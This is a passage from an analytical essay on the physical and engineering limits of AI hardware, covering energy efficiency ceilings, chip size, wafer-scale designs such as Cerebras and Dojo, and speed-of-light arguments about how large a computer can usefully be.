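| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 200 million |
| Sending one bit off a chip | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | 350 million to 3.5 billion |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

Part of the excess energy is needed for reliability. Random thermal motion can push a bit over an energy barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). If the barrier were only kT ln 2 high, that probability would be one half and the bit would be useless. An H100's transistors switch about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second in total, assuming that a tenth of them switch at each tick of a 1.83 GHz clock. To keep thermal errors below one a day, the barrier must be about 56 kT, or 80 times the Landauer limit.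 This model is simplified, but it agrees with the published estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, which range from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switch.

Wires account for much more energy. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which has barely changed in fifteen years because it depends on the wires' proportions, not their size. Charging and discharging one millimetre of wire at 0.7 volts takes CV² ≈ 10⁻¹³ joules, nearly as much as a 16-bit multiplication. An H100 at full speed uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, and based on the figures in the table, arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of that.

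Two other bounds limit computing speed according to the energy a system contains, rather than the energy it turns into heat. Under the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a quantum system with average energy E can pass from one distinguishable state to another at most 4E/h times per second, where h is Planck's constant. That is about 6 × 10³³ times per second for each joule. Bremermann's limit uses E = mc² to convert mass to energy, and allows about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, some 35 orders of magnitude below the limit for one kilogram of matter, so any real machine will reach its limits on heat long before it reaches either bound.

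### Reversible computing

Landauer's argument applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because three different pairs of inputs produce an output of 0. If a gate also outputs enough of its inputs to reconstruct the rest, it loses no information, and there is no physical minimum on the energy it uses. In principle, a computer could be built entirely from these reversible gates.

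The practical attraction has more to do with wires than with Landauer's limit. An ordinary circuit connects a wire to the full supply voltage all at once and later dumps the charge, so it loses CV² each time. If the circuit instead raises the voltage gradually over a time t, the heat from charging a wire with resistance R is about

heat = (RC / t) × CV²

provided that t is much longer than RC. Charging ten times as slowly wastes a tenth as much, and the circuit can return the stored energy to the supply afterwards. This is called adiabatic switching. It could bring savings while chips are still millions of times above the Landauer limit.

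Reversible computing has two drawbacks. A machine that runs ten times as slowly needs ten times as many circuits for the same throughput, and it must also store and later undo the intermediate results that an ordinary chip overwrites. Designers would have to rework the circuits so that signals arrive in step, which is why Ho and colleagues leave the approach out of their estimate. One commenter on Veedrac's essay called it a laboratory curiosity, and another placed it somewhere between self-replicating space probes and warp drive. Veedrac hoped for "a few technology jumps with modest but meaningful gains", and estimated that a tenfold improvement on present technology would equal about another decade of progress. Accelerators already cost far more than the electricity they use, so a method that saves energy by adding hardware has a poor commercial case for now, though that would change if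 power became scarce enough.

### The ceiling for present technology

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient chips could become without such a break. CMOS, the technology in their title, is the standard way of building digital circuits from two complementary types of transistor. They excluded reversible and analog computing, optical connections, and designs that compute inside the memory. They counted operations on 4-bit numbers, the least precise format they thought practical for training, which made the efficiency ceiling as high as possible.

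They calculate a ceiling from each of two costs. For transistors,

FLOP per joule = 1 / (energy per switch × switches per FLOP)

A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch in each operation, so the minimum is about 30 switches per operation. Real chips also need control circuits, and more of their transistors may switch, so the upper estimate is 3,000. If each switch uses 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, transistors alone limit efficiency to between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

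For wires,

FLOP per joule = 1 / (capacitance per metre × length of each wire × wires per FLOP × V²)

The number of wires is the same as the number of switches. The average length ranges from 12.5 to 190 nanometres, depending on how small transistors get, and the capacitance from its present value down to a tenth of it. The voltage ranges from 0.1 to 0.6. Theory allows a transistor to switch on as little as 36 millivolts, but Ho and colleagues consider this unrealistic in a working chip. Multiplied out, these inputs give anything from about 2 × 10¹³ to 10¹⁹ operations per joule. (The paper prints a top value of 1.3 × 10¹⁸, apparently a slip, since its own inputs give ten times that and its text elsewhere uses 10¹⁹.)

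They also checked leakage, but ignore it because it is tiny in the fin-shaped transistors that replaced an older type. Eighty billion fin-shaped transistors leak about a hundredth of a watt in total, while the same number of the older type would leak 520 watts, most of an H100's power.

A real operation uses energy in both transistors and wires. Ho and colleagues therefore drew random values from all the ranges many thousands of times and added the two energies each time. The geometric mean of the results, the natural average for numbers that span many orders of magnitude, was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

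To compare this with the H100, which does not compute in 4-bit numbers, they assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the ceiling becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

Most of that room for improvement depends on wire improvements that nobody has planned. In the 2022 IRDS roadmap, capacitance per metre stays the same for fifteen years, the gate pitch stops shrinking at 38 nm, and the voltage falls only to 0.6 V. With those values and 300 wires per operation, the middle of the range, the formula gives 2.4 × 10¹⁴ four-bit operations per joule, only about ten times better than the H100. So 200-fold is a fair estimate of what the physics of CMOS allows, but the industry's plans point to something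 much closer to tenfold. Any further gain would come from designs that move charge over fewer wires.

### The gap in 2026

Any update of the 207-fold figure has to use the same number format as the original, because a chip does many more 4-bit than 16-bit operations per joule. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, but doesn't state the number format. The size of the remaining gap depends heavily on the format.

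| If the 10¹³ operations are | CMOS ceiling (per joule) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 470-fold |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120-fold |
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 29-fold |

The first row is the most plausible. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators perform on the order of 10¹⁶ four-bit operations per second at their peak and draw a little over a kilowatt. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that the current generation, Rubin, has twice Blackwell's 4-bit throughput and, at ordinary speeds, produces nearly twice as much output per megawatt as the best Blackwell racks. If the energy per operation has halved accordingly, the gap for a 2026 accelerator is about 240-fold. This estimate is crude because it infers a chip's efficiency from the amount of text a whole rack produces.

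The gap is no smaller than it was for the H100 because, under the square rule, each of the H100's 16-bit operations in effect counts as 16 four-bit ones, and real hardware gains less than that from shorter numbers. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports speed-ups of up to three times for running models and 1.9 times for training when going from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, whereas the square rule predicts four times. Halving the width of a number quarters the work of multiplying it but only halves the number of bits to move, and moving bits uses much of the energy.

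A 240-fold gain would take about 21 years if operations per joule keep doubling every 2.7 years. But training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, a rate that multiplies their size by 240 in less than four years. Better efficiency can supply only a small part of that growth, so the rest has to come from more power or longer runs.

Forethought offers a higher number as well. Its estimate of about two orders of magnitude within present technology comes directly from Ho and colleagues, so it adds no independent support to theirs. For technology near the Landauer limit it estimates about six. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it must erase at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps:

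3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule / 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

That is 3 million times today's 10¹³, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. The calculation leaves out the energy needed for reliability and wires. A safety margin of 80 times the Landauer limit would alone remove nearly two of those orders of magnitude, and a practical multiplier discards far more than ten bits per multiplication. Six orders of magnitude is best read as the physical upper limit for an irreversible machine, and no known design comes close to it.

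### Dettmers's case that the gains are over

Even if physics leaves room for improvement, engineers may not achieve it. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks they mostly won't. He is well placed to judge because he is known for developing methods for running models on low-precision numbers. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) recalls leaving that field in 2024 partly because its returns were diminishing.

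Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that performance per cost "maxed out" around 2018 and that all gains since then have come from features that designers can add only once. He lists 16-bit arithmetic, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that speeds up data transfers within the chip, 8-bit arithmetic and finally 4-bit arithmetic. His research identified the best low-precision formats, and manufacturers have already adopted them. He expects further changes in format to save memory or speed up arithmetic, but not both. Like Ho and colleagues, he sees the movement of data as the underlying problem. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but a chip with vast arithmetic power is useless if its memory cannot supply data fast enough.

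He says that significant gains from individual GPUs are already over, that improvements to whole racks will run out in "maybe 2026, maybe 2027", and that scaling as a whole has one or perhaps two years left. He bases the last claim on cost, because better models need exponentially more computation, and until now exponentially better chips have kept that affordable.

The main published reply came a week later from Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that utilization is often only about 20% in state-of-the-art training runs and below 10% when running finished models. He also argues that developers have barely begun to train in 4-bit numbers, and that the models of late 2025 were trained on older hardware and don't yet reflect clusters of 100,000 of the newest chips. He and Dettmers later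 debated the question on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). According to the episode's listing, Dettmers stressed memory movement and Fu stressed unused performance.

Fu's figures are good evidence against the claim that scaling has a year or two left, but not against the claim about chips. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would give a one-time fivefold gain. Training in 4-bit numbers is likewise the last item on Dettmers's own list. A reader of Dettmers's essay raised a different objection, that it ignores analog hardware such as memristors, which store a value as a resistance and can compute with it in place. Such hardware would directly reduce the energy used to move data, and the CMOS ceiling doesn't apply to it, but its promised gains of several orders of magnitude have yet to be achieved.

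Rubin is the first real test. According to Ibarra and colleagues, it produces nearly twice as much output per megawatt as the best Blackwell racks at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as much at 200. The cloud company CoreWeave took the measurements on an engineering sample, and nobody has verified them independently. Nvidia's headline figure of ten times is less informative because it compares Rubin with Blackwell racks running year-old software. *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, also from Nvidia, claims that late Blackwell systems deliver up to 25 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation. That figure calls for similar caution, because Nvidia attributes part of the gain to linking 72 accelerators closely instead of 8, which improves the rack rather than the chip.

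Even a twofold gain is hard to reconcile with the view that significant improvements have ended. CoreWeave ran both Rubin and the older comparison system in 4-bit arithmetic, so the gain did not come from using fewer bits per number. However, Rubin's memory supplies data 2.8 times as fast as late Blackwell's, which helps more with running models than with training them. Some of Rubin's new features also closely fit Dettmers's prediction. One stores weights in about 3 bits each and multiplies them at 8-bit precision, which saves memory but slows the arithmetic. Another skips half the values in certain calculations, and Nvidia has published no data on how this affects accuracy.

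The gain is smaller when measured in money, the measure Dettmers used for his 2018 peak. Running a Rubin accelerator costs its owner $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for the earlier of the two Blackwell versions. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that each token still costs about a third less on Rubin than on that Blackwell version at ordinary speeds, and about two-thirds less at high speeds.

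## How large a single chip can be

Training systems have to grow mainly by using more silicon, which means either larger chips or more of them. Veedrac's essay treated die size as "a market issue rather than a fundamental technical limit", since dies on sale ranged from 88 mm² in a phone to 46,225 mm² in a machine from Cerebras, which uses most of a wafer as one chip.

Four things make large chips hard to build: the limited area a machine can print at once, defects, signal delay in long wires, and supplying power and cooling.

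### The printing field

A lithography machine shines light off or through a patterned plate, called the mask or reticle, and projects the pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its size. It then moves to the next position and repeats the exposure. The largest area it can expose at once, called the reticle limit, is 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm². Nvidia's A100 is 826 mm², or 96% of that limit. Accelerator makers therefore have little room to enlarge their dies, whereas phone makers choose small dies for commercial reasons.

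The newest machines print an even smaller field. They collect light over a wider angle (a higher numerical aperture) to print finer detail, and their optics have to shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold. A mask of the same size therefore produces a field of only 26 × 16.5 mm, or 429 mm². No law of physics fixes the mask's size, and a larger one would restore the full field, but mask makers would have to replace much of their equipment.

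### Defects

Dust and small flaws in processing ruin a few spots on every wafer. If they fall at random with an average density D, a die of area A has D·A defects on average, and the chance that it has none is

Y = exp(−D·A)

The table uses a density of 0.1 defects per cm², a typical value for a mature process.

| Chip | Area (cm²) | Average number of defects | Share without a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
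| Phone chip (Apple A14) | 0.88 | 0.09 | 92% |
| Half of the printing field | 4.29 | 0.43 | 65% |
| Full printing field | 8.58 | 0.86 | 42% |
| Cerebras wafer | 462 | 46 | about 10⁻²⁰ |

Defects tend to cluster, so engineers use more elaborate formulas, but these give similar yields for ordinary dies. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) estimates a yield of about 60% for a 510 mm² die at 0.09 defects per cm², where the simple formula gives 63%.

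If a manufacturer throws away every defective die, each working square millimetre costs about 2.2 times as much on a die that fills the printing field as on a phone chip. Accelerator makers reduce this loss by selling imperfect dies. The H100 has 144 processor blocks, but Nvidia sells it with only 132 switched on, so a die with a few bad blocks can still be sold. Makers of wafer-sized chips have to accept imperfect ones too, because every chip that large will have defects.

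### Wires across a chip

A wire has resistance and capacitance along its whole length. Doubling the length doubles both, so the delay grows with the square of the length:

delay ≈ 0.4 × r × c × L²

Here r and c are the resistance and capacitance per millimetre, and L is the length. If r is 1,000 ohms, a round figure for illustration, and c is 0.2 picofarads, a signal takes 80 picoseconds to travel 1 mm and 72 nanoseconds to travel 30 mm. The 30 mm trip lasts more than 130 cycles of an H100's clock.

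Designers avoid the square by inserting repeaters, small amplifiers that restore the signal at regular intervals. With a repeater every millimetre, each adding perhaps 20 picoseconds, the delay becomes

delay ≈ L × (80 + 20) picoseconds, with L in millimetres

With repeaters, the 30 mm trip takes 3 nanoseconds, and a trip along the 215 mm side of a Cerebras wafer takes about 22 nanoseconds instead of nearly 4 microseconds. Signals still travel about thirty times slower than light in a vacuum, so resistance limits their speed on a chip much more than the speed of light does. Repeaters also use power and space.

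Even with repeaters, a large chip can't work as a single circuit in which every part responds within one clock tick, so designers divide it into many cores that work mostly on local data. According to *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026), each of the 900,000 cores on the WSE-3, the third Cerebras wafer, exchanges messages only with its four immediate neighbours. Wire delay restricts how engineers can organise a large chip more than how large they can make it.

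### Current, heat and warping

A wide flat chip is difficult to build because it is hard to get the current in and keep the materials together. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) describes both problems. Heat density limits stacked chips but is not the obstacle here. A Cerebras wafer gives off about 20 kilowatts, or 43 watts per cm², which is half the 86 watts per cm² of an H100.

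Drawing 20 kilowatts at around one volt requires more than 20,000 amperes. Ordinary chips take their current from regulators placed around them, so it has to flow inwards from the edges. If the chip's width doubles, the current quadruples while the resistance of the path stays about the same, so the voltage lost on the way to the centre quadruples too. Cerebras instead feeds current at right angles to the wafer from more than 300 regulators spread over its surface.

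The other problem is that a circuit board expands more than silicon when it warms. Suppose the difference is 12 parts per million per degree and the assembly warms by 50 °C. At the edge of a die that fills the printing field, 14 mm from the centre, the board shifts relative to the silicon by less than 10 µm, and solder can flex that much. At the edge of the wafer the shift is about 65 µm, comparable with the width of a solder joint, and the joints would break. If the layers can't slide, they bend, and for a given curvature the bow grows with the square of the width.

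Cerebras had to invent a flexible connector that absorbs the movement, a clamp that holds the layers in place and the machines that assemble them. The wafer's other face slides against a polished copper plate with water flowing behind it. Kundu and colleagues consider these problems solved "at the first order", but say that the solutions are expensive and their long-term reliability is not yet established. Trilogy Systems tried to build a mainframe from wafer-scale chips in the 1980s and failed.

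### Several dies in one package

Most accelerator makers print several dies and join them in one package. Nvidia's B200 contains two, each of about 800 mm². A single 1,600 mm² die would exceed the printing field, and at 0.1 defects per cm², only 20% of such dies would be defect-free. At the same defect density, 45% of the 800 mm² dies would be defect-free, and Nvidia can test them and pair only the good ones.

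Assembly also reduces yield, because each die needs thousands of connections that can fail. *Wafer-scale Computing* cites research in which more than 99.99% of individual connections worked, but only 81% of dies were fully connected because each had over 2,000 connections. A faulty package wastes the good dies and memory inside it.

Commercial packaging does much better than that. TSMC builds most large AI packages using a method called CoWoS, which places dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring. It measures package size in reticles, or multiples of the printing field. Its largest package in production is 5.5 reticles, about 4,700 mm² including the memory, with a yield above 98%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 by the numbers* (2026). TrendForce (2026) reports that some customers' products reach 99%.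 Focus Taiwan reports that Intel's competing method, EMIB-T, yields about 90%.

The next packages are much larger. TSMC (2026) has scheduled a 14-reticle package, about 12,000 mm², for 2028. It would hold roughly ten large compute dies and 20 memory stacks. A bigger version with 24 stacks should follow in 2029. TSMC's previous plans stopped at 9.5 reticles (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, 2026).

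TSMC also expects to offer SoW-X in 2029, a system of 40 reticles with 64 memory stacks on a wafer-sized base. At about 34,000 mm², it would approach the area of a Cerebras chip, but with separately tested dies and far more memory. The plan has slipped two years from the date given in Wccftech's *TSMC cutting edge SoW-X packaging set for mass production by 2027*.

Yields may fall as packages grow. If losses rise in proportion to area, a 98% yield at 5.5 reticles becomes 95% at 14 and 86% at 40. Those yields are tolerable, although warping could lower them further at the larger sizes. TSMC's roadmap therefore shows no sign of a hard limit. But going from 5.5 to 14 reticles in about two years makes packages only 2.5 times larger, while training runs, at their recent pace, grow 16 to 25 times larger in the same period. Larger packages therefore can't replace larger clusters, even if TSMC can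 build enough of them.

### A whole wafer as one chip

Cerebras gets past the reticle limit without a larger mask. TSMC prints the same pattern repeatedly across the wafer in the usual way, leaving narrow strips called scribe lines between the copies. A saw would normally cut the dies apart along these strips, but Cerebras and TSMC run wires across them. According to Kundu and colleagues, cores on either side of a strip can exchange data at the same bandwidth as cores within one field.

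The wafer can work despite defects because its cores are tiny. With an average of 46 defects per wafer, a defect-free wafer has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, but fewer than one wafer in a billion would have more than 100 defects. If each defect disabled one core and any spare could replace it, 100 spares among the 900,000 cores would be enough for practically every wafer.

In practice, a spare core has to be near the core it replaces, and a defect can also hit the connections between cores. Cerebras therefore builds in spare cores and links and configures the network to route messages around the dead ones, so that software can still use the chip as a complete grid. Every spare takes up area that could otherwise be used for computation, and *Theseus* (2024), a study of wafer-scale design, treats this trade-off as critical.

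Kundu and colleagues compare the silicon lost to defects on a wafer of H100s and on a WSE-3. An H100 block takes up 6.2 mm² and a Cerebras core 0.05 mm², so if each defect disables one block or core, the H100 wafer loses about 360 mm² and the Cerebras wafer little more than 2 mm². These sizes appear to be each chip's total area divided by its number of cores, so the comparison ignores wiring and shared memory, which need protection of their own. Even so, a designer can make a chip much larger without losing more of it to defects, provided that the parts that fail are small.

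Memory is a harder limit than yield. The wafer has no DRAM and stores its data in SRAM, with 48 kilobytes beside each core.

| Wafer | Year | Transistors (trillion) | Cores | SRAM (GB) | Memory bandwidth (petabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-1 | 2019 | 1.2 | 400,000 | 18 | 9 |
| WSE-2 | 2021 | 2.6 | 850,000 | 40 | 20 |
| WSE-3 | 2024 | 4 | 900,000 | 44 | 21 |
| WSE-3 Turbo | 2026 | 4 | 900,000 | 44 | 43.2 |

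The wafer's memory capacity has barely grown since 2021, largely because SRAM cells stopped shrinking. Kundu and colleagues estimate that training takes 8 to 16 GB of memory per billion weights. At that rate, the wafer's 44 GB is enough to train a model of roughly three to five billion weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. For larger models, Cerebras keeps the weights in separate memory cabinets and streams them onto the wafer one layer at a time.

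The newest wafer can exchange 2.4 terabits (0.3 terabytes) per second with the outside, which limits how fast weights can be streamed to it. One trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, so sending them once takes almost seven seconds. To keep the wafer running at its advertised peak during that time, a developer would have to process more than 800,000 tokens with each pass of the weights.

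Kundu and colleagues count it as an advantage that a single wafer with enough external memory could hold a model of ten trillion weights. Holding the same model would take 417 B200s. They don't discuss how long training it on one wafer would take. At the newest wafer's peak rate of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a training run the size of Grok 4's would last more than 60 years.

Kundu and colleagues, who work for a consultancy, compare peak specifications instead of measured speeds, so their performance figures need careful interpretation. At peak, a rack with two WSE-3s can perform about 2.2 times as many 16-bit operations per watt as a rack of B200s, but only about 1.1 times as many 8-bit operations. At their estimated prices, the B200 rack offers between 1.4 and 2.9 times as many operations per dollar as the WSE-3 rack.

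Most measured results come from running trained models rather than training them. Cerebras (2026) reports that its new CS-4 system, with three wafers, generates more than 4,400 tokens per second for one user of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems. Cerebras ran the test itself, and the task favors the wafer's high memory bandwidth because the system has to read the model's weights again for each new token. The wafer has more than 5,000 times the memory bandwidth of a single B200 GPU, but the speedup is much smaller, evidently because of other delays and because the GPU systems use several GPUs at once.

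Cerebras has largely settled on inference, which Reuters' *Cerebras launches new server chip, system designed to speed AI chatbots* (2026) describes as its target. In a joint product with Nvidia, the GPUs process the user's prompt and the wafers generate the answer. We can infer little from these choices about what wafers could do in training, but they do mean that the largest chip in the world has not displaced ordinary accelerators for that work.

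More SRAM would leave less room for cores, since the wafer is already full. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on top of the logic in its CS-6 system, two generations away. The company expects this to let it make the chip smaller.

### What became of Dojo

Veedrac's argument relied on Tesla's Dojo, a design between packages and whole wafers. Tesla cut its 645 mm² dies apart, tested them and mounted 25 good ones on a wafer-sized base to form a tile with 16,125 mm² of silicon. *Theseus* suggests that this may give better yields than Cerebras's method. According to Tesla's specifications, each tile could exchange 36 terabytes per second with its neighbours, 120 times what the newest Cerebras wafer exchanges with the outside, so a large piece of silicon can still have fast external connections.

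Elon Musk ended Tesla's Dojo project in August 2025. He called the second generation "an evolutionary dead end" because Tesla's plans had converged on AI6, a chip for vehicles and robots as well as data centres, as Electrek's *Elon Musk confirms killed Tesla Dojo but reason raises eyebrows* (2025) reports. The project had also lost about twenty engineers to a start-up run by Dojo's former head. In January 2026 Musk revived the name for a third generation meant for computing in space, according to Jacobs's *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown, pivots to "space-based AI compute"* (2026).

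Each original Dojo tile had only 11 GB of SRAM. Dojo 3 will instead use several dies with stacked HBM, a change that Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* attributes to the memory that modern models need. It is unclear whether Tesla has given up on wafer-sized tiles altogether. Dojo's history doesn't show that a grid of neighbouring tiles stops working at some size, but Dojo, Veedrac's best example of such a grid, never became a leading training machine.

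### What each boundary costs

Veedrac was right that physics sets no maximum die size near today's. But for an accelerator maker, the reticle limit is more than a market preference, and getting around it takes a great deal of engineering.

A limit on chip size doesn't limit the size of a training system, because large training runs are split across many chips. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take about 580 of the newest Cerebras wafer-scale chips at 40% utilization. If the printing field shrank by half, manufacturers could put twice as many dies in each package to keep the same amount of silicon in a cluster.

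However, bandwidth drops at each boundary between wafers. A straight cut across the middle of the newest Cerebras wafer would pass through about 950 links between cores, which together carry some 14 terabytes per second if each core's bandwidth is spread evenly over its four links. That is nearly fifty times the bandwidth leaving the wafer. The links across the whole wafer carry 53.5 petabytes per second, almost 180,000 times what leaves it, but this ratio overstates the loss because the total counts every short hop between neighbouring cores.

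Delay also increases when a message leaves the wafer. A message reaches a neighbouring core in about a nanosecond, if a hop takes one tick of a 1 GHz clock, but takes at least two microseconds to reach another wafer. Cerebras gets the delay that low only by linking wafers directly, without network switches. Such links can be less flexible than a switched network when traffic has to be rerouted or a part fails, according to Network World's *Cerebras reimagines AI cluster design with switchless CS-4 architecture*. Sending a bit off a chip also takes up to about 17 times as much energy as sending it across one.

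Larger chips postpone these losses because a training system needs fewer of them, so more of the traffic stays inside each chip. But a chip's area grows with the square of its width, while its edge grows only in proportion to the width, so each connection along the edge has to serve more arithmetic as the chip gets larger. The newest Cerebras wafer has more than fifty times the peak arithmetic rate of a B200, but the B200 can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with other GPUs, six times the wafer's external bandwidth.

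## The speed of light and the moon-sized computer

Light in a vacuum travels about 300,000 km per second, or 30 cm per nanosecond, and no signal can go faster. Grace Hopper, a computing pioneer and US Navy officer, used to hand admirals a 30 cm wire when they asked why satellite communication was so slow. *Grace Hopper's Nanosecond* calculates that a message relayed through a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 35,000 km up, takes at least 234 milliseconds to arrive.

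Glass slows light by about a third, so a signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. Veedrac's essay cites an optical link, from the company Ayar Labs, that can span 2 km with a delay of about 10 microseconds, nearly all of it travel time. The speed of light accounts for most of the delay between buildings or cities, but not inside a chip.

### The thought experiment

Veedrac's premise about the moon-sized computer rests on a comparison between silicon and the brain in *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*:

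1. Neighbouring neurons exchange signals with a delay of about 1/200 of a second, or 5 milliseconds.
2. Brains are intelligent despite this delay, so intelligence doesn't require faster exchanges.
3. Light covers about 1,500 km in that time.
4. Two electronic parts can therefore be 1,500 km apart before they communicate more slowly than neighbouring neurons do.
5. The moon's radius is 1,737 km, so a computer would have to be about that large before its delays were worse than the brain's.

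Veedrac imagines two iPhones floating in space, each simulating a neuron, with a laser link between them. The phones could fall behind real neurons only if they were very far apart or took a very long time to calculate. A 3 GHz processor completes 15 million clock cycles in 5 milliseconds, which is ample for a simple model of a neuron, so only distance could make the phones slower.

The calculation is generous in assuming that the signal travels for the whole 5 milliseconds, with no time left for computing, and that it moves through empty space. In fibre, it would cover 1,000 km. That is still far larger than any data centre, so these corrections matter little to an argument about orders of magnitude. In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac restated the claim as "effectively unbound by physical limits" and remarked with some surprise that the world's richest man had since more or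 less proposed carrying out the thought experiment.

### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and he was clearer about which distance he meant. He asked how large a system can be if a signal must be able to travel between any two of its parts and back within 10 milliseconds. That allows 5 milliseconds each way, the same as in Veedrac's argument, but Bostrom's condition applies to the full width of the system:

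width = signal speed × 5 milliseconds

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 120 metres per second, so if signals must cross a brain within 5 milliseconds, it could be about 60 cm wide. With signals travelling at the speed of light, an electronic system could be 1,500 km wide, the size of a dwarf planet, with about a twelfth of the moon's volume. Veedrac gets a larger machine from the same 5 milliseconds by treating 1,500 km as a radius. A message would need nearly 12 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of the moon.

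According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, electronic components could communicate about two million times as fast as neurons. Volume grows with the cube of width, so an electronic system could fill about 8 × 10¹⁸ times as much space as a biological one with the same delay. Bostrom argues more broadly that a skull limits how many components a brain can have, while a machine has no such limit. The comparison supports that point well but is weaker evidence of how a machine of that size would perform.

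### Where the 1/200 of a second comes from

The delay in the first premise is less well supported than it looks. Veedrac originally wrote that neurons fire at around 200 Hz on average. A reader cited an estimate that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 firings per second, and Veedrac conceded the mistake, suggesting that 200 Hz was perhaps an average peak rate. A neuron's firing rate also doesn't measure how long its signal takes to reach the next neuron, and crossing the gap between two neurons usually takes only about a millisecond.

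Jacob Cannell, who argued with Veedrac about power in the comments, had listed other timescales in an earlier post on the speed of thought, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*. He put the maximum firing rate of neurons at around a kilohertz, the brain's decision-making cycles at 3 to 33 per second, and the fastest human reactions at about 150 milliseconds. Each timescale implies a different limit on how far apart the parts of a machine could be.

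| Timescale in the brain | Time | Distance light covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest interval between firings | 1 ms | 300 km |
| Interval at a peak rate of 200 Hz | 5 ms | 1,500 km |
| One decision cycle | 30–330 ms | 9,000–100,000 km |
| Fastest human reaction | 150 ms | 45,000 km |
| Interval at the average cortical rate | 6 s | 1.9 million km |

The answers range from the size of a small country to five times the distance from the Earth to the moon. Even the smallest is far larger than any existing computer site, so the error over firing rates doesn't refute the argument. But the moon's size happens to match only one of several timescales, so it isn't a special threshold.

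### Intelligence without a deadline

A more serious weakness is that the argument sets no time limit on learning. Brains show that a system with slow connections can be intelligent once it has learned, and can learn if it has enough time. A person takes about twenty years to reach adulthood, while developers train a model in months. At 200 exchanges per second, twenty years allows about 1.3 × 10¹¹ exchanges one after another. To fit as many into 100 days, a machine would have to complete each in less than 70 microseconds, during which light travels only about 20 km.

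A training system may be able to span more than 20 km because it learns differently from a brain. A person goes through events one at a time, while a cluster can process millions of tokens in a single batch, so it may need far fewer exchanges in sequence. The 20 km figure still shows that a deadline alone can shrink the machine by a factor of more than 70. The distance a real training run can span depends on how many of its steps have to happen in order, and the brain is a poor guide to that number.

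The brain's wiring also differs from a cluster's. Most connections in the cortex run only a few millimetres, and comparatively few fibres join distant regions. The brain is therefore evidence that intelligence can tolerate slow exchanges between neighbours, but much weaker evidence about a system in which every part needs data from every other part before any can continue, as in an all-reduce.

Short connections also support Veedrac's case. If engineers wired a moon-sized machine like a brain, most of its messages would travel a tiny fraction of its width and arrive much sooner than signals between neurons. Only the few long-distance messages would take several milliseconds. Neural networks suit this layout, as they suited Dojo's grid. With spare memory, the machine could keep copies of the weights in several places, so fewer messages would have to travel far.

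Veedrac calculates the delay for a network with 1,000 layers. If each layer waits 10 microseconds for a signal to cross 2 km of fibre, a pass through the network takes an extra 10 milliseconds, which a user would hardly notice. But Veedrac doesn't repeat the calculation at the scale of the moon. With 1,500 km of empty space between successive layers, one pass would take at least 5 seconds. A language model needs a pass for each token it writes, so a 500-word answer would take nearly an hour. The network would give the same answer as a compact machine, so in that sense it would be just as intelligent, but few people would find it useful.

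### Why fast machines have to be compact

Veedrac compares a machine's delays with a brain's in seconds. A delay can also be measured by the number of operations a component could have performed while it waited. By that measure, the delay over any given distance grows as components get faster. Bostrom's chapter puts the speed of electronic components at about ten million times that of neurons, but the speed of communication at only two million times. If a machine the size of a brain used both advantages in full, a component could perform five times as many operations while a message crossed the machine as a neuron could while a message crossed the brain.

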